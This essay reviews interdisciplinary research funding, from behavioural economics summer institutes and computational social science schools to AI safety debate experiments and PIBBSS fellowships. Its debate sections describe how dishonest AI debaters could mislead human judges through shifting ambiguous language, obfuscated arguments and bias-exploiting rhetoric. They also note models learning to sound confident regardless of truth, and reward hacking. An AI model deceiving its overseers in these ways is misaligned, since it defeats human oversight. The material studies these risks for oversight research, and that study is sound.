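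The Society's second journal published a series of replies. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) accepts that psychology dominates but thinks the indicators exaggerate the problem. Psychologists who might contribute outnumber anthropologists by ten to a hundred times. Anthropologists also tend to publish in books, which an analysis of journals misses. Bender gives the example of an article that cites 51 sources. More than half are anthropological, but only two of those appeared in anthropology journals.

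Bender also looked at the second journal, where 13 of 42 themed collections included some anthropology. But its editors invite work from outside the mainstream, so the figures are good evidence that editors can keep a small discipline involved by asking for its work, and weak evidence that its researchers would contribute uninvited. An AI safety funder that wants a few anthropologists or sociologists among hundreds of computer scientists will probably have to seek them out.

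Other replies reject the standard itself. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, argues that the field doesn't need a single theory, and *Missing the Forest for the Trees* describes it as healthy, though it hasn't developed as its founders expected. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, also think the field is thriving and that the criteria don't suit it. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, disagrees more directly, because he thinks the field does have a coherent subject: what minds are, where they come from and how they work.

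These defences don't fit together very well. If cognitive scientists already share a coherent subject, they hardly need to argue that coherence is unnecessary. The people who wrote these defences also work in the field and have reasons to think well of it. Goldrick is more critical in a later article. He argues that recruiting people from more disciplines would treat only the symptoms of the underlying problem, which is that cognitive scientists have too narrow an idea of how to study the mind.

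Much of the dispute is about what counts as success. Sloan didn't get one science with one body of theory, if that is what it wanted, but the field has done well if a lasting meeting place is enough. One such meeting took place at a cognitive science conference in Rochester in 1982, where the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had a beer with Eric Wanner, who had just joined Sloan. Their conversation led to the programme that helped establish behavioural economics, a large result that none of the four indicators could have detected.

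Cognitive science is less useful as a meeting place to a student, who needs a degree that employers understand and a department that might offer a job. An older report, *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, warned that universities would struggle to set up cognitive science degrees across several departments. A student who trained in psychology or computer science and went to cognitive science conferences could get much of the field's benefit without depending on a cognitive science department to hire them.

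### Economists who were willing to be influenced

Behavioural economics gives economic theory a more realistic account of how people think. Standard theory, for example, assumes that people care about what they end up with. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

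Wanner, a psychologist, asked the two men how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. In the Russell Sage Foundation's account of the field's origins, Kahneman recalls telling him that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on it. He also said it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and that Wanner should support economists "who were willing to be influenced". In 1983 Sloan's first grant in the area paid for the economist Richard Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Thaler later said that behavioural economics crystallised in his mind during that year.

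Wanner soon became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, and took the project with him. The two foundations ran it together until Sloan withdrew in 1989. Russell Sage spent $8.3 million on it from 1986 to about 2011, or roughly $330,000 a year. In the first eight years, Russell Sage made 60 research awards and hosted three groups of visiting scholars, according to the research notes *Behavioral economics*.

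Behavioural economics had little support at first. Wanner remembered a 1986 conference in Chicago where financial economists presented papers that he thought were attempts to ridicule the field out of existence. In *A Sense of Mission*, the historian Heukelom (2012) argues that the foundations' money was modest and that they contributed more by giving a small group of researchers the sense that they were changing economics. He adds that American foundations often picked a few scientists and kept supporting them until they succeeded.

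In 1992 Russell Sage cut the annual budget and handed much of the planning to a group of researchers, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, which included Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. The group initially had about $100,000 a year, which it decided to spend on young researchers through small grants and a two-week summer school for about 30 doctoral students and new faculty. The summer school first met in 1994.

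#### Why they trained economists

Economists decide what economics journals publish and whom economics departments hire, so a psychologist could be right about economic behaviour and still have little effect on either. Kahneman thought that prospect theory would have had little impact on economics if it had appeared in a psychology journal. He and Tversky published it in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, after spending about three years preparing for objections. They also wrote it as a formal theory, which Kahneman thought economists required before they would take a paper seriously.

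Earlier attempts to bring psychology into economics took a different approach. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used the term "behavioral economics" in the 1940s and surveyed consumers about their plans and attitudes. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing the economists' model of rational choice with one in which people settle for a good enough option. Simon won a Nobel prize in 1978, but neither man changed mainstream economics much.

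*A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) collects historians' explanations of why the later group did better. Its members published in general economics journals, while many followers of the older tradition had journals and a society of their own. The later group kept the standard model as an account of how a rational person would choose, and studied how real people depart from it. They were also lucky with their timing, because Simon had criticised economists when they were confident in their theories, but by the late 1980s economists faced awkward findings and were turning towards empirical work.

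*Behavioral economics* treats the older tradition as a natural control group for the newer one. Simon's group had support from the Ford Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research, so a lack of money probably isn't why it had less influence. But the two groups also differed in their theories, mathematics, decade and personalities (Simon liked to join the opposition to whichever discipline was dominant). With one case on each side, the comparison can't show how much the decision to train economists mattered.

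### The Russell Sage summer institutes

The school has kept much the same form for thirty years. Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics* (2026) announces the 16th school, at a conference centre near Boston from 28 June to 7 July. It is open to doctoral students who have finished their first year and to people who earned a PhD within about the last two years. Psychologists can apply only if they have advanced training in economics.

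The Russell Sage Foundation's institute teaches psychology in the form that economists use. Its 2022 timetable included prospect theory, errors in judging probability, and mathematical models of procrastination. Other sessions applied these ideas to labour, household finance, companies and poor countries. Economics departments already hire in these areas, so participants could use the ideas while still working in a recognised field of economics. They also met individually with the teachers, and a session on the last day covered how to do the research.

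The Russell Sage Foundation awarded $199,998 for the 2026 institute, according to its *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*. With about 30 participants, that is roughly $6,700 each, compared with more than $100,000 per student in the IGERT doctoral programme. This comparison overstates the institute's cost advantage, because someone else has already paid for its participants' years of training in economics. Still, a funder could run the institute 15 or more times for the price of one $3 million IGERT grant.

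#### Where the alumni went

Early participants included David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became professors at Harvard, and Terrance Odean, who went to Berkeley. Mullainathan led research at the US government's consumer finance agency. Laibson has run the institute with Matthew Rabin since 2004. The economist Justin Wolfers, who attended as a student, later wrote that all the young economists who had been there were now professors, and that the institute had made them productive much sooner. The Russell Sage Foundation says most of the field's leaders are former participants.

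The economist Colin Camerer called the foundation's support of the field "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made", but he had helped organise the first institute. The alumni's record isn't enough to show that he was right, because the institute selects students who would often have become professors without it. It asks recommenders for each student's approximate rank in their doctoral class and for comparisons with previous participants.

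The foundation's statement about leaders could also be true if the institutes had only a small effect. Sixteen institutes with 30 participants each would have taught about 480 people. If the field has 40 leaders and 30 of them attended, 450 participants did not become leaders. Once the institute was well known, almost every ambitious young behavioural economist would have applied, so most leaders would be alumni even if the lectures taught them nothing.

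Thaler makes the narrower, more plausible claim that the institutes made some of the best graduate students more likely to consider behavioural economics as a career and gave them a network of economists with similar interests. If so, the institutes only had to change what good students worked on, and choosing students who would succeed anyway was part of the plan. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place should therefore count how many people in each group went on to do behavioural economics, not how many became professors.

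Some of them would have done so without any help, because the subject was already growing. Prospect theory appeared four years before the first grant, and two specialist journals and a society were founded between 1980 and 1982. Other institutions helped later. CASBS, a Stanford research centre, brought together a group of behavioural economists and psychologists for the 1997–98 academic year. The foundations' early support probably made more difference than their later support. Few other funders wanted to pay for Thaler's year in Vancouver, but by the 2000s a talented student could find behavioural economists at several leading universities.

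#### Success without a merger

Behavioural economics didn't unite its two disciplines either. Truc's *Forty years of behavioral economics* (2022) finds that psychology became less important to the field from the 1990s onward. By the standard Núñez and colleagues applied to cognitive science, behavioural economics would also be a failure, with economics dominating instead of psychology. Yet few people call it one, because economists changed their theories and the field's researchers got jobs.

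Some of the researchers broadened their work once they were established, as did many of the biomedical specialists in Berkes and colleagues' study. Svorenčík and Truc report that Laibson, Camerer and the economist Ernst Fehr had published more than half of their previous decade's work outside economics journals. Their careers show that a narrow start needn't prevent broad work later, though three famous people can't show that specialising first and broadening later is the best order.

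A field can also grow faster than the evidence for its ideas. Behavioural economists became known for nudges, small changes to the way people face a choice, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. By 2017 the OECD had counted 202 institutions applying behavioural research to public policy. But Svorenčík and Truc also cite a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues, who found no evidence that nudges work in general after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. The professorships and prizes are evidence that the programme built a field, but a funder still has to judge separately whether the field's advice is good.

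### Two weeks of computational social science

Computational social scientists study society using large datasets, such as social media posts, and methods from computer science. Salganik and Bail held the first Summer Institute in Computational Social Science (SICSS) at Princeton in 2017. It was for social scientists and data scientists, from doctoral students to new faculty.

The ODISSEI site in Rotterdam, which planned for about 20 participants in June 2026, combines lectures with group problem sets and covers topics such as the analysis of text as data. A site in North Dakota taught cluster analysis, which sorts similar items into groups, and topic modelling, which finds recurring themes in thousands of documents, according to its SICSS timetable. Participants also do their own research in groups. At Duke in 2018, for example, a group of eight studied political polarisation and contact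 with the other side.

In ODISSEI's *The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science with Chris Bail*, Bail explains that he considers these projects the central part of the course, partly because participants can safely fail at them. The Snowbird experiment also supported learning to collaborate by working on a real problem.

#### How the sites multiplied

In the second year, students at seven partner sites watched livestreamed lectures from Duke and also learned from local researchers, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Summer Institute in Computational Social Science*. Former participants later organised many of the sites. The table counts the sites SICSS lists for each year, including the main one.

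| Year | Sites |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 8 |
| 2019 | 12 |
| 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 29 |
| 2024 | 24 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 26 |

The number of sites peaked in 2022 and has been fairly steady since 2024. More than 50 places have hosted the institute, so many have stopped or skipped years. The 2026 list includes Nairobi, Karachi, Ouagadougou and Buenos Aires. Courses last from five days to three weeks.

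The Stanford site planned to invite 25 to 30 people in 2026. If all 26 SICSS sites took between 20 and 30, they would teach 520 to 780 people in one summer, more than all the Russell Sage institutes have taught since 1994. Some sites are probably smaller, but SICSS still operates on a larger scale. Russell Sage has kept its institute small, with famous teachers, while SICSS lets any university, company or government agency apply to run a course, so the quality of its teaching must vary more.

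#### What the institutes add

The growth in sites shows that universities want to host the course and that former participants value it enough to organise a site themselves. It doesn't show that the course leads participants to do more or better research. People who give up two weeks of their summer to learn programming would probably have learned some without it, from a university course or a colleague. Computational social science was also growing independently of SICSS, because social scientists were gaining access to more digital data and cheaper computing.

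Selection may be a smaller problem at SICSS than at the Russell Sage institutes. SICSS says its Stanford site particularly welcomes people with limited experience of computational methods. A sociologist who has never written a program has more to gain from two weeks of teaching than a top economics student who has already read the main papers. Her later articles would also show whether she used the new methods. SICSS has hundreds of participants a year, so it could run a larger lottery than UKRI's for the last few places at its popular sites.

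Two weeks is too short to turn a sociologist into a machine-learning researcher, but it may be enough for her to learn which of her questions the methods could answer and to discuss the rest sensibly with a computer scientist. Language models can now write much of the code that such courses used to teach, and Bail has begun to ask what the institutes should teach instead. Participants probably need less practice writing programs and more practice judging whether the results mean what they appear to mean.

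A short school carries little risk for the trainee. A sociologist who attends one returns to her department with the same supervisor, degree and nearly the same list of publications. She avoids most of the pivot penalty and can still borrow from a second discipline. If the course is useless, she has lost two weeks, whereas a student who chose the wrong interdisciplinary doctorate could lose years.

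#### Whom to teach in AI safety

The Russell Sage institutes teach economists ideas from psychology, while SICSS mostly teaches social scientists tools from computing. An AI safety funder could run a school of either kind. Kahneman would advise starting with the people whose habits need to change. If the aim is for AI companies to train and test their systems with a better understanding of human judgement, those people are mainly machine-learning researchers. Teaching psychology to 30 of the most promising ones for a week might do more than a grant to psychologists for papers that the companies might not read.

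The analogy has a limit, because economists could add loss aversion to a model without running an experiment. A machine-learning researcher who needs to know whether people can spot an AI system's mistakes has to recruit participants, design fair comparisons and avoid leading questions. A week is long enough to learn why these tasks are difficult, but not to become good at them, so the researcher would still need to collaborate with a psychologist. The psychologist would need to know enough about machine learning to notice when the experiment tests the wrong thing. A SICSS-style course could teach that, and the two schools together would still cost far less than a doctoral programme.

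## Experiments with human judges in AI safety

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that machine-learning researchers couldn't make AI safe without learning more about people. The article starts with how developers teach AI systems what people want. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a model to predict the replies, and then train the AI system to produce answers that the model rates highly. Random mistakes in the replies mostly cancel out, but systematic ones don't. If people tend to prefer confident answers, for example, the system will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

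Irving and Askell wanted to find such problems early, but the language models of 2019 were too weak for realistic tests. They therefore proposed experiments in which people play the part of the AI. These experiments need no machine learning, but they require someone who can design a fair test of human reasoning, and Irving and Askell acknowledged a lack of experience outside machine learning. They called for psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to collaborate closely with machine-learning researchers, but didn't ask for people trained in both.

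Most of the experiments since then concern one method, called debate. They give some idea of whether social science has improved AI safety research.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge, who knows less than either system, decides which made the better case. In training, the winner gets the reward, so both systems learn to make whatever arguments persuade the judge. Debate can also help a person decide whether to trust an answer from a trained system.

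Irving and Askell use the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. The traveller doesn't need to know anything about passports, and the systems don't need to discuss every advantage of each place. A skilled debater raises its strongest objection, so if that one fails, the others would probably have failed too.

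Debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. The 2018 paper argues, by analogy with complexity theory, that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power could use debate to answer questions thought to be far too hard for that judge to solve alone.

Real judges have biases as well as limits. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would produce better answers if judges were willing enough to drop a mistaken belief when someone exposed it, and worse answers below that threshold, because the debaters would learn to exploit the mistake. Nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treated this as a question for experiments with people.

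### Early debates between people

The first tests were informal. In one, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, and one of them had to lie. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but each player could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture, until one pixel could show who was right.

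Irving and Askell didn't trust this result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed. An AI system might not, so the honest player's win could reflect a weakness specific to human liars. Experimental psychologists learn to look for flaws like this one. Irving and Askell decided not to run a full version without designing it more carefully.

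They also tried debates on theoretical computer science with laypeople as judges. In one, even the judge who was present throughout believed the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest debater noticing. In a later debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges picked the honest debater. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggested that small changes in the format could decide who wins.

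OpenAI planned to continue this work. When it announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it advertised full-time jobs for social scientists and mentioned regular meetings with the organisers of a workshop at CASBS, the Stanford centre that had earlier hosted behavioural economists.

Further OpenAI experiments with human debaters, which Barnes described in 2020, showed two ways for a dishonest debater to win. UK AISI's research agenda for *Cognitive science* summarises them. One was to use ambiguous language and switch meanings when challenged. Barnes and Christiano proposed to prevent this with cross-examination, which relies on going back to a debater's earlier state of mind. An experimenter could do this with an AI system by saving a copy of it, but not with a person.

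The other was the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that is very hard to find. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false theorem with a 200-step proof in which one step is wrong. The honest debater knows the theorem is false but can't find the bad step, and can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater would say the same about a sound proof, so the judge can't tell whether the complaint is true.

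Debate experiments with people are the best evidence for Irving and Askell's proposal. They exposed a serious weakness, obfuscated arguments, years before AI systems could debate well, and theorists have been working on it since. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues published a new form of debate meant to avoid some obfuscated arguments, though UK AISI's agenda lists it as untested with people. The experiments are weaker evidence that the field needed social scientists, because anyone who ran enough debates between determined players might have found the same weakness.

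### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their debaters read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. For comparison, some judges took part in "consultancies", in which they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

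Each judge reported a probability for each answer and could end the debate at any point. The score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who put 80% on the correct answer loses 0.32 points, and another round is worth its cost only if it raises that 80% to about 83%. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe, which is why experimental economists use similar rules. An economist might still have objected that the judges received the same hourly pay whatever they scored, with only a leaderboard to motivate them.

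The study had only 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Six were members of the research team, and twelve others came from New York University's debating team. The researchers worked at the university and at two AI companies, Cohere and Anthropic, and for outside skill they recruited competitive debaters rather than social scientists. This was a sensible choice, because a test of debate needs people who can lie well. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy.

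Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and people as judges. They spent five weeks on seven pilot experiments, collecting 2,362 judgments on 144 questions, before running the main experiment on new questions. People judged less accurately when weaker models debated, an encouraging result because it suggests that skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that training debaters to win made judges more accurate. In consultancy, skill seems to have the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

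In the studies by Michael and Khan, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may have helped mainly because each side had a reason to quote the passages that the other left out. Future AI systems may instead know more than their judges because they reason better, and debate did worse in experiments closer to that situation. Google DeepMind's review describes a 2024 study by Rein, with mostly negative findings, in which models debated computer code in front of people who couldn't program. Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges in 2024 and found that, when there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate.

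### Judges who already have an opinion

Psychologists have known for decades that people examine an argument less critically when they agree with its conclusion. The story experiments couldn't test this, because nobody has prior beliefs about an unfamiliar science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft, on which about half of them started with the wrong general belief. The table shows how often judges were right before and after they saw the arguments.

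| Judges and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped the sceptics as much as it helped people with mainstream views, which suggests that the sceptics' beliefs didn't put them below Irving and Askell's threshold, at least for these claims.

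The gain of 16 points in the science debates is less impressive than it looks, because the group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, a final accuracy of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 49% in the consultancy group. However, another group who read debates before discussing them improved from 52% to 63%, which makes a real benefit more likely. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements and didn't have experts check them.

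The researchers' affiliations include departments of computer science and mathematics, a neuroscience laboratory and a brain research institute, and the experiment's design draws heavily on psychology. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. The researchers calculated in advance how many participants they would need, and they modelled the group discussions on an earlier study of collective judgement.

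The discussions didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 63%. When the researchers combined individual verdicts, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3%. These figures are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean the weighted vote was right in only about two more groups than the simple majority.

#### Rhetorical tricks

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters could exploit known biases. The five researchers, all at Brown University, took their list of biases partly from research on human decision-making and the courts, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They wrote debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or anchoring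 (fixing the judge's attention on an early claim). The altered side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. They also had no group of judges who heard only one side, and the tricks might work even better on such judges, so "compromised" is a strong word for what they found.

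Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The stories may explain this difference better than the speaking order does, because the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. Using both orders for each story would have separated the two explanations.

Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better reasoners to begin with, but the result might still help judges. Liu and colleagues note that courts have used checklists to make judges' decisions more consistent, and a checklist for debates would be easy to test.

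### Models in place of human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models. If debate works with model judges, safety researchers might need less help from psychologists.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team in August 2026, reports that training models through debate, with a language model as judge, made them less likely to get high scores without doing the task properly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also tests debate as a source of training rewards. According to Carro and colleagues, it found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

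Model judges don't reliably predict how human judges will respond to a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The models may have gained less than people because they often knew the answers already. Developers who want to know how a debate will affect people still need to test it with people.

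### What social scientists have added

UK AISI has done the most to follow Irving and Askell's advice, and Irving has worked on its alignment research. Its research agenda lists several of their 2019 questions as topics for funding, including whether groups judge better than individuals and whether confident judges should be given more weight. In 2025, cognitive scientists could apply to its alignment fund for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need in order to work.

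The alignment team also has a cognitive scientist, Konstantinos Voudouris, with a PhD in psychology. His work shows how psychology can correct a theory. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes an attempt to design a debate that is safe if the judge is wrong on no more than a small fraction, $\varepsilon$, of questions. Experiments could estimate that fraction. But in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) pointed out that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. A judge who is wrong on one question in 100 may look reliable, but a debater who can find that question every time can still mislead them.

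Voudouris suggests using juries. If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time. A jury is therefore more accurate than a single judge only when the judges are right more than half the time. If all three share the same bias, the jury adds nothing. Whether people's mistakes are independent is a question for psychology, which mathematics alone can't answer.

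These examples support the claim that some alignment questions need social science. The results depend on facts about people, and several would have been hard to guess, such as the finding that group discussion did not help.

The evidence that collaboration supplied the social science is more mixed. Carro and colleagues came from several disciplines, and UK AISI employs psychologists alongside theorists. But the 2023 study relied mainly on AI researchers and student debaters, and researchers can learn to register a hypothesis or calculate a sample size without a psychologist on the team. Later experiments have more judges and better controls than the early ones, but this may partly be because they used AI debaters, which cost much less than people. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has had a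 "limited role" in how companies develop advanced AI. The same group's *AI alignment is a human problem* calls the human judgements behind alignment "strikingly under-examined". The group has an interest in promoting its own field, but its assessment is discouraging seven years after Irving and Askell's article.

There is no good evidence that people trained in two disciplines do better safety research than teams of specialists. No published study seems to test whether the quality of safety research depends on the researchers' training. Voudouris is a psychologist who learned about alignment, and his work looks useful, but a psychologist and a theorist working together might have had the same ideas.

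#### Attitudes to studies with people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, come closest to such a comparison, though they measured attitudes, not results. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those in governance or in sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people who use it. When asked about serious current risks, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than other methods, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful.

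Most of the participants came from a conference that mixes disciplines, so technical researchers elsewhere may be less sympathetic to human studies. Even these participants ran fewer human studies than they thought worthwhile, which they blamed mostly on lack of time and money. One interviewee had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000, and another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Given those costs, a grant to pay experimental subjects might produce more human studies than a psychology course would.

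Career pressures also affect this research. One doctoral student described slipping social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser. A theorist avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to take a woman who did them less seriously. Training wouldn't solve either problem, since both researchers already wanted to do the work.

### Co-authors in safety and ethics

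Co-authorship data show who works together, which is a step towards knowing whether collaboration helps. In Roytburg and Miller's network of safety and ethics researchers, removing the 200 best-connected of the 4,564 authors raises the share of links within one category from about 83% to about 90%. Only 609 of the 6,442 papers matched keywords from both fields.

This is weak evidence about social science in particular. All the papers come from AI conferences, where many of the people who publish on fairness are computer scientists. A psychologist who studies human judges and publishes in psychology journals wouldn't be counted, and neither would Irving and Askell's article, which appeared in an online journal.

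Roytburg and Miller didn't record how the connecting authors trained or whether their papers were any better. Researchers could look up these authors' degrees and ask reviewers to rate their papers without seeing the names. They could do the same for alumni of safety fellowships. If most connecting authors turned out to have trained in one discipline and found good colleagues in another, funders would have less reason to pay for training in both.

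## Fellowships and doctoral centres in AI safety

Many people who retrain for AI safety do so in a fellowship of three or four months. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the fellowship most relevant to interdisciplinary training. It recruits researchers from other subjects and pairs them with mentors who work on AI safety. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept its old name.

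### The first three PIBBSS cohorts

The first fellowship, in summer 2022, lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. According to PIBBSS, about five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology and two from economics. The other two were a chemist and a computational social scientist. Each fellow received $3,000 a month. Before the fellowship began, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on the risks of AI.

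The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI safety. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. These are all opinions from people with a stake in the programme.

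PIBBSS reported that its fellows made progress but finished too little work that other researchers could read. The organisers partly blamed academic incentives, because fellows often aimed for a paper when a forum post would have reached other safety researchers months earlier. Aiming for a paper may have been the right choice for them, since a forum post is unlikely to impress a hiring committee in biology. PIBBSS also reported that fellows who wanted to apply their subject to current AI systems needed more machine learning than the programme taught them, and that those with little research experience struggled. The programme attracted few people from law, political theory or institutional economics.

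The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Nora and Dusan, who ran it, describe several changes in their *Retrospective*. Fellows spent six weeks together in Prague, wrote reports at the start, middle and end of their projects, and presented their results at a public symposium. The organisers also chose fellows with more research experience, about three years more on average than in 2022. Fellows were typically finishing a PhD or had recently finished one.

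Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the research this time and gave the reports some of the credit. But better fellows might have produced better work without the reports, and because PIBBSS changed both in the same year, their effects can't be separated. A few fellows worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well. That could matter to other programmes because mentors are scarce, but PIBBSS allowed it only for people it already trusted to work alone.

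In 2024 the fellowship moved to London and supported 12 projects by fellows who were even more senior than the previous cohort. Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10, according to PIBBSS. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. That is good for a newcomer but not exceptional. Fellows who ran experiments still needed more technical support, two years after PIBBSS had identified the problem.

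The fellowship had more than 73 alumni by mid-2026, and PIBBSS planned another cohort of about 20 in Cape Town from November. Most of the 2023 fellows studied natural systems, such as brains and ant colonies, rather than societies. The programme therefore provides better evidence about bringing neuroscientists and physicists into AI safety than about bringing in social scientists.

### A law professor and a neuroscientist

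Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, was a fellow in 2023. His paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using existing compensation law to make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create. He relies on strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, and punitive damages, which make it pay more than the harm cost.

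The difficult case is a disaster too large for anyone to insure. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $1 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is only $100 million and it has too little reason to be careful. Now suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If courts would add $9 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the company's expected cost rises by $900 million, and it now faces the full $1 billion. (The figures are invented.)

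This argument requires good knowledge of liability law but hardly any of machine learning. The fellowship probably gave Weil the problem, people to discuss it with and time to write. He also remained a law professor, so he could publish the paper in his own discipline without having to start again in another.

Adam Shai had a PhD from Caltech and more than ten years' experience in neuroscience when he joined PIBBSS as an affiliate, a longer position than a fellowship. In 2024 he, Paul Riechers and others published *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. A transformer is the type of neural network used in most language models, and the residual stream is the internal activity that passes from one layer to the next.

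A simple example shows what a belief state is. Someone picks one of two coins at random and starts flipping it. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 30%. After one head, the probability that the coin is A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

After a second head, the probability is 0.88. Anyone predicting the next flip should track this probability, even though nobody asks which coin it is. With three coins, the probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. According to the paper, transformers, which learn only to predict what comes next, form an internal map of such probabilities for the hidden states of whatever produced their data.

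The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory about what a system has to remember to predict a process. Neuroscientists often search recordings of brain activity for a quantity that an animal seems to be tracking, so Shai's training probably prepared him well to look for one in a network. But he had co-authors, so the work can't show that one person needed to know both subjects. Shai later founded Simplex, an organisation that continues this research.

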